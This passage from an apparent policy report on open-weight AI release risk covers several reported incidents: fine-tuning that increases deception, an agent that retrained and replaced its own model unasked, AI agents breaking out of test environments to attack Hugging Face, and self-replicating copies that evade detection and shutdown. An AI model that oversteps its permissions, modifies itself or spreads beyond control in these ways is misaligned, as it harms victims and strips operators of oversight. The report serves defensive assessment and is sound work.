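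A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Deception rose most consistently. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 across all behaviours but scored 0.425 on deception. At that score, a model that had given deceptive answers in 50% of tests would now give them in about 71%.

Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment, and their most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, has only 14 billion. The choice of training data probably explains much of this difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data. Ministral-3-14B also lost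 some general ability during fine-tuning, so part of its high score may reflect wrong answers instead of worse tendencies.

Operators with clean data face less risk. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the misalignment scores stayed near zero. But the data may need to be very clean, because Liu and colleagues report that training data with 1% to 5% bad examples was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. A firm that trains a model on ten years of its own customer emails is unlikely to know whether 2% of them are misleading.

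How much of this is the developer's fault depends on where the tendency comes from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already has. If so, the developer released a model with a latent bad tendency, and the operator activated it. Domingues and colleagues describe the explanation as still contested, with rival accounts pointing to the intentions implied by the training data or to the training process itself. The persona paper cites a study that tried to prevent the problem by changing a model's original training data. All four versions became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

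### Agents that retrained their own model

The person running a model may not know that somebody has modified it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a set-up in which one open-weight model powered both an application that translated plain English into a database language and the coding agent that maintained the application. Irregular had invented the language, so at first the application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the system.

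The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and could deploy a new version. It decided that the model was the problem and, without being told to train or replace anything, fine-tuned it and replaced the copy that ran both the application and the agent's own future sessions.

Irregular found that agents proposed this more often when training tools and weights were available, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or files mentioned training, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. In further experiments, a model updated this way reproduced sensitive information it had absorbed during training, without access to the original source. Another lost a refusal it had previously learned.

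Retraining was a sensible repair, and a human engineer might have chosen it too. The agent also had every tool it needed, which few operators would provide by accident. The result is important for open weights because it combines two of the cases in the table. The operator set an ordinary goal, the agent chose fine-tuning as its method, and the new model had tendencies that neither the developer nor the operator had tested. Customers of a closed model face much less of this risk because the agent can't reach the weights. An operator of open weights can prevent it by storing them where the agent can read but not replace them, and by requiring a person to approve any new version.

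### What tests of the original weights can show

These findings suggest that a developer's tests of a model's tendencies are a poor guide to how modified copies will behave. The deterioration in fine-tuned models' scores ranged from almost none to more than half of the maximum possible, and good behaviour beforehand did not protect against it. Even Qwen3.8-27B's near-perfect result may not hold for other training methods. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the model's unusual design limited what their method could change, since the method reached the attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text to each other, in only 16 of 64 layers.

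Most unmodified copies still behave as the developer trained them to, because they have the same weights and so produce the same range of outputs when given the same instructions and input. Nobody knows what share of running copies is unmodified, but many users have no means of changing the model. OpenRouter's customers, for example, get whatever version of an open model the host has loaded. Liu and colleagues cite OpenRouter figures in which open models accounted for about a third of all text processed in late 2025.

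But a model can behave as trained and still behave badly. Before any fine-tuning, the models tested by Domingues and colleagues gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time on test items chosen to reveal deception. An agent's behavior can also drift while its weights stay the same. Liu and colleagues found that agents picked up unsafe shortcuts as they accumulated memories and tools, and that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection.

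A low rate of bad behaviour can also add up across many copies. Suppose an unmodified agent oversteps its limits once in 1,000 tasks and does 20 tasks a day. Its owner would see this about once every seven weeks and might dismiss it. Ten thousand such agents would overstep their limits 200 times a day. Ordinary copies could easily cause most incidents, though modified ones may well cause the worst.

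A developer can learn something about modified copies before release, because how a model reacts to fine-tuning is a property of the published weights. The developer could reasonably start by fine-tuning the model on Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets, plus a few of the clean but imperfect datasets that companies use. Together with tests of the original weights under everyday instructions, this would cover the hospital, the hobbyist and the firm that retrains a model carelessly. It would not cover the attacker, who can train the model to have whatever tendencies the attack requires. If the attacker then publishes that version under a harmless name, the next person to download it may run an AI actor at home without intending to.

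## Whether anyone can find and stop an unmonitored copy

If outsiders could reliably notice a harmful copy and shut it down, an assessor would have less reason to plan for the worst operator. A flaw that testers missed before release might then do damage in only one place, for a few hours. Stopping a copy this way would require someone who can see the harm and someone with the power to end it, and they are often different people.

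### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

After the incidents of July 2026, people used "rogue AI" to mean several different things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four of them. Breaking in means getting into somebody else's system without authorisation, and breaking out means leaving an environment that was supposed to contain the AI. OpenAI's models did both when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The other two, full escape and infiltration by an AI insider, are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near.

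The victim of a break-in is likely to notice it, but the operator is best placed to notice that a system has broken out. After a full escape, the system would be running where its operator couldn't switch it off, so somebody else would have to find it. In July, OpenAI was still running the models itself, so it could stop them.

To escape fully, an open-weight model only has to get a copy running out of its operator's reach, because its weights are already public. Air and colleagues came close to showing this with their chain of four rented machines. When they ended the experiment, the last copy was working and could have attacked another target. But the researchers controlled all four machines, so nothing had escaped.

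The lack of any known escape is good evidence that no AI system is spreading quickly and attacking many companies. It is much weaker evidence that no single copy is running on a neglected server, because it isn't clear who would report one.

### Who could notice a copy, and who could stop it

The table lists what each outside party can see and do. Computer emergency teams, often run by governments, coordinate the response to cyber attacks.

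| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Where their power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and GPU hosts | Payment details, how busy the machine is, network traffic | Stop the machine and close the account | At machines they don't own |
| Model repositories | The published files, download counts, some users' accounts | Remove a model or attach a warning | At files people have already downloaded |
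| Internet providers | How much data a customer sends and where, but rarely its content | Warn or disconnect the customer | At other providers' networks |
| Owners of affected machines | Unfamiliar programs, logins and files | Remove the copy and fix the weakness | At the machine the attack came from |
| Police and emergency teams | What victims and companies report | Police can seize hardware; emergency teams can warn other targets | At national borders, and at cases nobody reports |

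Companies that rent out graphics cards have the most direct power to stop an unmonitored copy, and they matter most for large models such as GLM-5.3, which few people can run at home. But a graphics card that is busy all night is normal business for these companies, so they will usually need a complaint before they suspect anything.

Identity checks would help the host act on that complaint. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could be used in cyber attacks. The department had not finalized the rule by the middle of 2025. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have done little about the deployments discussed here. It left out American customers, and it required reports only about training, so a customer could have rented a server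 to run GLM-5.3 for a year without triggering one.

Extending identity checks to everyone who rents a powerful server would make it harder for an attacker to rent one under a false name. The host would also know whom to contact if someone complained about a hobbyist's agent. But if an agent breaks into a server rented by someone else, the account is in the victim's name, so the checks wouldn't identify who launched the agent.

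Besides removing files, repositories can help developers warn users. Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in and share contact details before they download a model, so a developer who found a serious flaw could write to all of them. This might be enough for the hospital, which would want to know, but it would not reach people who got the model from a friend or another site. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is a discouraging precedent for relying on takedowns. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Many countries outlaw such material, but its makers still have working tools.

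An internet provider could stop the hobbyist's agent from harming anyone online by disconnecting the home. But the provider has little evidence that the agent is there. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about as large as a big video game, so downloading them wouldn't stand out, and an agent that sends emails produces hardly any traffic. Disconnecting a customer also cuts off the rest of the household, so a provider would want strong evidence first.

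The owners of affected machines have the best record so far. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its network. But both employ security specialists. A volunteer who maintains a small website may notice only that it has become slow, and can clean it up without learning where the attack came from.

Police, unlike the private companies, can act against hardware in somebody's home, but they need to know whose home it is. They are also slow across borders, because a formal request for evidence from another country can take months. Air and colleagues' chain crossed several borders within hours. Hosts in those countries could act much faster if they cooperated voluntarily, and emergency teams already have contacts for such requests.

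### From the attack to the operator

The Hugging Face case shows how much a competent victim can find out alone. According to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had notified law enforcement of a breach by an attacker using an AI agent. It emerged only on 21 July that no human was involved. OpenAI knew what it had been running and could come forward. If the attack had come from a downloaded model whose operator wasn't reading the logs, the search for a human attacker might have gone on much longer.

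Governments would face the same problem on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyber attack. The players said that correctly identifying who was responsible was a key need, because it would shape the international response. A country that blames a rival government for something an unattended agent did could start a conflict. About a week after the attack in game time, RAND told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, but in a real crisis someone would have to work that out.

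Investigators might start by identifying the model. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics, meaning methods for establishing where a model came from and how people use it, among the areas of open-weight safety with unsolved technical problems. Three methods are available in some form:

- **Declared ancestry.** Whoever uploads a modified model can name the original on its page. This is cheap and covers many honest developers, but it is voluntary.
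- **Comparing weights.** Light fine-tuning changes most of a model's numbers only slightly, so anyone who has both files can usually tell that one came from the other. Investigators can do this after seizing a machine or finding a suspicious upload.
- **Fingerprints.** Before release, a developer trains the model to give an odd, specific reply to a secret prompt. An investigator who can get that prompt to a suspect agent can check the reply without seeing any files, though later fine-tuning may weaken the fingerprint.

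Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, could exchange text with the agent that attacked him but had no access to its files, so only a fingerprint could have helped him. At best, it would have identified the model. If that model had been as popular as gpt-oss-120b, he would have been hardly any closer to finding the operator.

Identifying the model would still be useful. Incident-reporting laws depend on the developer knowing that its model was involved, and a developer that knew could also warn other operators. If several parties had modified the model in turn, a record of its ancestry would help narrow down which version introduced the fault.

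### When copies make more copies

A system that spreads gives outsiders more to notice. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics cards, new model-serving programs and network scanning. But the host or internet provider might see the transfer, the machine's owner might find the new program, and the next target might detect the scan. They would not necessarily connect these signs.

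Air and colleagues give several reasons why detection would be difficult in practice. Their agents transferred the weights in various ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders can't look for one pattern. Companies that work with AI move large models and start new servers all the time, so an agent doing the same might not stand out. Copying takes less than an hour, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

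These reasons are plausible, but Air and colleagues didn't test them, because their targets had no intrusion detection. The 10-day figure also describes intrusions in general. An agent that scans a whole network might be detected sooner, and a small firm with no security staff might take far longer to notice an intrusion.

The faster a system spreads, the faster defenders must remove it. Suppose the number of copies on household devices doubles every three days when nobody interferes, in line with the slow spread Zhou and Freeman expect. If defenders need 10 days to find and remove half of any group of copies, the number still doubles about every four days. It falls only if defenders can find and remove half in less than three days.

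Zhou and Freeman warn that a system like this would have no central point to shut off. Air and colleagues also write that there would be "no single off switch", only a growing population of agents that nobody owns. This is true of copies that carry their own weights, as most of the successful ones in Air and colleagues' tests did. But most copies of the worm that Guan and colleagues built relied on a model running elsewhere, so whoever controlled that model could have disabled all of those copies at once.

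A copy's need for suitable hardware also helps defenders. A server with data-centre graphics cards is expensive, so its owner will probably want to know why the cards are busy. The owner of a cheap TV box has no such reason to look, but a copy spread across these boxes runs very slowly. Gaming PCs may be the most worrying targets, because they are powerful enough to run a small model and their owners are rarely security experts.

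Patching is the closest thing defenders have to a central switch, since one update can close the same weakness on thousands of machines. Sourbut notes that cybercrime already costs trillions of dollars a year and that societies largely manage it, partly by finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. AI-driven attacks would strain this system but not make it useless. An ordinary worm that depends on one flaw stops spreading once most machines have the fix, but an AI system could look for another flaw. Zhou and Freeman point out that it could also work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

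A patch also protects only the machines that get it. Researchers tracked exposed Ollama servers for a year and found that few moved to a patched version, and makers of cheap household devices often stop issuing updates. Ordinary defences will probably keep a spreading system out of well-run networks, but plenty of neglected machines may remain open to it.

### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice to stop such a system by force if everything else failed. It assumes an AI that is spreading around the world, threatens human survival or the US government, and can keep going without human maintainers. That is far beyond anything Qwen3.6-27B could do, but the paper shows what governments could try as a last resort.

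The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, so many data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

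Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful. The easiest target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If all 13 went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses could keep communicating. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

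Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools that use up the computing power the rogue system needs or find and delete its copies. He considers these tools speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

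The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer says these would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. They are also the realistic choice for today's models, if someone knows which machine to switch off.

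## Which default follows when deployments are unknown

No outside party can reliably find and stop a harmful copy, so an assessor has to decide before release what kinds of deployment to assume. There are three plausible defaults. The first is an unlimited worst case, in which every operator gives the model everything it could use. The second is a bounded worst case, in which the operator is also permissive but has stated limits on money, hardware and time. The third is an estimate of how many deployments of each kind there will be.

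### One example, three answers

All the figures in this example are invented. A model has 10,000 running deployments, and a share q of them are permissive and unwatched, like the hobbyist's. Each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a given year, and the others cause none. If deployments fail independently, the chance of at least one serious incident in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.001q)^10,000

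The part in brackets is the chance that a deployment picked at random does no serious harm. Raising it to the power of 10,000 gives the chance that none of the 10,000 deployments does serious harm.

To see what the release adds, suppose people were already running an older model in the same deployments, and its chance in each one was 80% of the new model's.

| Share permissive and unwatched (q) | Chance of at least one incident, new model | Same chance, older model | Added by the release | Average incidents a year, new and older model |
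|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 1.8 points | 0.1 and 0.08 |
| 10% | 63% | 55% | 8 points | 1 and 0.8 |
| 100% | 99.995% | 99.97% | 0.03 points | 10 and 8 |

At q = 1%, the release adds less than two percentage points, but only if the new model just replaces the old one. If it also led to 5,000 extra deployments with the same 1% share, the chance would rise to 13.9%, and the release would add more than six points.

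The unlimited worst case corresponds to the bottom row, where harm is nearly certain with either the older model or the new one. The release therefore seems to add almost nothing, even though it causes two more serious incidents a year. An assessor who assumed the worst everywhere and considered only the increase in the chance of an incident would approve almost anything. When q is large, the average number of incidents is the better measure.

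An assessor can test a bounded worst case without knowing q, by setting up one permissive deployment with stated resources and watching what the model does. This gives evidence about the 1 in 1,000 figure, which depends on the model. The estimated spread does need q, which depends on the operators and is known only roughly. If q is between 1% and 10%, the yearly chance of an incident is between 9.5% and 63%.

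### "Could it?" and "how likely?"

Safety engineers have separate methods for these two questions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. In a deterministic analysis, engineers pick a few severe but credible accidents and check, under pessimistic assumptions, whether the system can withstand them. The result is a pass or a fail, not a probability. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. In a probabilistic analysis, engineers map as many accident sequences as they can and estimate realistically how often each will occur and how much harm it will do.

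All five industries combine the two approaches. The nuclear industry relied more on probabilities after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with deterministic analysis.

A worst-case test of an open-weight model is a deterministic analysis. If the model can't do serious harm with every setting at its most permissive, it hardly matters how many operators choose those settings. If it can, the test doesn't show how often it will do so. Wallace and colleagues write that their experiments on gpt-oss do not settle the overall risk of releasing it.

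Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Even if a model passes, a better harness might have revealed a danger that the testers missed.

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) criticizes people who imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. He says they consider only half of the risks and benefits, and can use the method to support any position. For example, a government could use this reasoning to ban open weights because an attacker might misuse them, or to refuse to ban them because a few companies might then control all advanced AI. Schneier wants people to estimate probabilities instead.

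One reader commented under the essay that nobody has a probability distribution for nearly unique events, and that making one up is worse than admitting ignorance. This applies to q. Nobody has measured it, so an assessor who sets it at 1% is determining the result by assumption.

An assessor can get around this by working backwards from a tolerable level of risk. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators set this level in advance and compare developers' estimates with it. If the regulator in the invented example tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a serious incident, q can be at most about 0.1%, or ten deployments in 10,000. The developer would have to show that no more than ten operators will be like the hobbyist who went to bed. Even if a random survey of 1,000 operators found none, the true share could still be 0.3%, or 30 deployments.

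So when the harm is serious enough for a regulator to want the chance that low, nobody can currently justify assuming anything milder than the bounded worst case. The estimated spread is more useful for small harms. If each incident cost a few hundred dollars, ten a year might be tolerable, and the release would pass even at q = 100%.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is also hard to measure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such incident, testers would need to run about 3,000 permissive deployments for a year each. Worst-case tests need fewer runs because they make harm more likely, for example by retraining the model or ordering it to attack something. They quickly show what the model can do, but the failure rate in such a test isn't the rate in ordinary use.

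### Why copies fail together

The formula treats deployments as independent. This is a poor assumption for copies of one model, because they have the same weights and therefore the same flaws. An email that tricks one copy into sending out passwords will probably trick many others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases among the things that agents built on similar models share.

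Even separately built systems fail together more than people expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic test by Knight and Leveson, in which different people wrote programs for the same task and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a recent study of 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. In that study, a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

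*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated financial markets, misleading information caused errors five to seven times as large as random noise did, because it made the AI agents go wrong at the same time. The paper predicts that these shared errors will persist as more agents join, whereas independent errors would tend to cancel out. It leaves open whether the same happens outside finance.

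*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that a measured excess of agreement between models can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for how much different models have in common. It casts less doubt on the similarity of copies with identical weights, although different harnesses and instructions will make those copies behave less alike.

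To see how shared flaws affect the result, suppose instead that there is a 10% chance the model has a hidden flaw that gives each permissive deployment a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw and does no harm. The average chance of serious harm per deployment is still 1 in 1,000.

| With q = 10% (1,000 permissive deployments) | Independent failures | One possible shared flaw |
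|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one incident in a year | 63% | 10% |
| Average number of incidents a year | 1 | 1 |
| Average number if the flaw exists | – | 10 |

The independence assumption therefore overstates how often a year will contain an incident and understates how bad the worst years can be. Ten incidents at once are harder for hosts and police to handle than one a year for ten years.

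Shared flaws also weaken oversight, for example when a company uses a second copy of the model to review what the first one does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that similar agents can be ineffective at overseeing each other, and that using models from several providers doesn't guarantee variety.

### The worst deployment or the sum of all

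Some harms add up across deployments. If 1,000 hobbyists' agents each do $500 of damage a year by sending junk messages and buying the wrong things, the total is $500,000, and no single deployment matters much. To estimate this kind of harm, an assessor needs to know how many deployments there are and what they typically do.

One deployment may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten well-equipped agents each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. That is 20 times the hobbyists' total, but about 99 years out of 100 would pass without any such damage. An assessor who studied typical deployments, or waited for incident reports, would probably miss the larger risk.

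With self-replication, either the total harm across deployments or the most dangerous single deployment can matter most, depending on r, the average number of further copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If r is below 1, each outbreak produces about 1 / (1 − r) copies in total, including the original, so two copies when r is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. The harm then grows roughly in line with the number of outbreaks, so the total matters. If r is above 1, a single outbreak can keep growing, and the most dangerous deployment matters most.

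The value of r depends on defences as well as the model. A release that is tolerable while most servers are well patched could become intolerable after someone discovers a widespread flaw, even though the weights and operators haven't changed. An assessor who isn't confident that r will stay below 1 should plan for the worst deployment.

### Do large resources come with oversight?

One objection to the worst case is that nobody would combine powerful hardware, full permissions and no oversight. Anyone paying for a large server will want to know what it is doing, and most people who leave agents unwatched own only one gaming graphics card.

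This has some merit. Renting eight H100 cards for 30 days costs about $14,000 to $23,000 at the prices Air and colleagues give, and few people would spend that much and then forget about it. Zhang's taxonomy separates infrastructure that somebody else can take away, such as a rented server, from infrastructure the actor fully controls. Most operators of very large models probably depend on the first kind, so a host could cut them off.

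But people who monitor an agent's costs don't necessarily monitor what it does. A finance department may query a $20,000 invoice and be satisfied to hear that it was for the coding agent. Anthropic has far more hardware and expertise than almost any operator of open weights, yet it took about three months to notice some of its own models' break-ins.

An operator doesn't need to pay for a whole server, because an agent on a cheap laptop can use a very large model through a hosting company. The host handles every request, but that doesn't mean anyone reads them.

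Even if deployments with powerful hardware were much more likely to be watched, some dangerous combinations would remain. As an invented example, suppose 5% of 10,000 deployments have powerful hardware, 20% have full permissions and 20% are unwatched. If these features were unrelated, about 20 deployments would have all three. If owners of powerful hardware were ten times less likely than others to leave an agent unwatched, there would still be about two. At that rate, a million deployments would include about 200.

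The objection therefore supports lowering the estimated share of such deployments, but not leaving them out of the tests.

### How other fields limit the worst case

Nuclear regulators have had to decide which attackers a power plant must be able to repel. For *Design Basis Threat* (2007), staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked at tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for, and analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare large ones. The document explicitly does not describe a worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine.

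The published rule describes the attackers in general terms. They may come in several groups, have help from an insider, use vehicle bombs and be willing to die. Confidential guidance gives the details, such as the weapons, and the commission can update it as threats change without rewriting the rule. A rule for open-weight models could work the same way. It would name the hardware, money, tools, run time and oversight that developers must specify. A separate document, which wouldn't need to be secret, would give the amounts and be updated every year.

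The commission's other limit is a worse model for AI. The commission requires plants to defend only against what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle, and leaves active defence against air attack to the military. In about 820 public comments, people called for steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft. The commission refused, but required plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued in a court brief that the threat plants must defend against should not depend on what private guards can handle.

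That criticism is stronger for open weights. A power company can at least rely on an air force to deal with threats it can't stop itself, but a developer that left well-funded operators out of its tests because it could do nothing about them would have no comparable body to rely on. The limits should therefore reflect what operators can plausibly obtain, whether or not the developer can defend against it.

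European product certification has a way to express such limits. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity it needs. Zhang's tiers could serve a similar purpose for AI. For instance, they divide money into five bands, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time into five, from under a day to over six months.

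Reactor designers also vary what counts as a pass according to how extreme the accident is. The IAEA's *Design extension conditions and the concept of practical elimination* (2024), from the UN-linked nuclear agency, sets out three standards:

- **Design basis accidents** must have little or no radiological effect, and nobody outside the plant should have to take protective action.
- **Design extension conditions**, which are more severe or involve additional failures, may require protective action outside the plant, but only for a limited time and in a limited area.
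- **Sequences that could lead to a large or early release of radioactivity** must be physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The agency calls this "practical elimination".

By analogy, a model should do no serious harm in a hobbyist's deployment. With a company's resources, it might do harm, but only harm that hosts and victims could contain. Developers would have to practically eliminate the possibility of a system that spreads faster than anyone can remove it. A reactor designer can sometimes use physics to show that something is impossible, but Touzet and colleagues say that the opacity of today's AI models is an obstacle to such strong guarantees. For open weights, the best available evidence may be a test, weaker than a proof, in which skilled people retrain the model to spread and it still can't.

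### Four test deployments

An assessor could turn this into a small set of standard tests. The amounts below are suggestions, and most correspond to tiers in Zhang's taxonomy.

| | Supervised office | Unwatched home | Unwatched company | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One server, no internet | One gaming card | Eight data-centre cards | Several servers, with the option to rent more |
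| Money | None | $100 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Tools | Open a record, save a draft | Terminal, browser, email and shopping accounts | Terminal, code store, cloud account, further agents | The company's tools, plus hacking software and stolen passwords |
| Approval | A person approves every draft | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Run time | One day | One week | One month | One month |
| Oversight | Full review | None | Somebody checks the bill | The attacker reads the logs and fixes problems |
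| Weights | As released | As released | As released, and carelessly fine-tuned | Refusals removed, trained to attack |
| Task | Write up notes | Errands | Keep a website running and cut its costs | Break into a network and stay there |

A very large model won't fit on the gaming card, so in the home test it would run through a simulated hosting company.

Testers would run all four tests in an isolated copy of the internet, with simulated shops, banks, cloud companies and strangers. They would have to check the isolation carefully, since agents in other tests have reached real systems. Inside the copy, the agents should be free to earn, borrow or steal more money and servers. Testers would watch without intervening, except in the office test, where review is part of the set-up.

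The assessor would learn more from the tests by also putting an older open model through the same set-ups for comparison, as in the worked example. When a model fails, the assessor can restrict one setting at a time, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments.

A month is a long time to delay a release; Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. Developers could start the longest tests on a near-final version of the model, as OpenAI did for its worst-case experiments with gpt-oss, and then repeat the shorter tests on the final weights.

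The home test would still miss rare failures. If 300 runs produced no serious incident, the true rate could be about 1% a week, or 100 incidents a week across 10,000 such homes. Testers should therefore also count smaller oversteps that are likely to be more common, such as trying a password nobody offered or opening an account nobody asked for. If the new model does these things twice as often as the older one in the same home, the developer has a warning before release, even without a serious incident.
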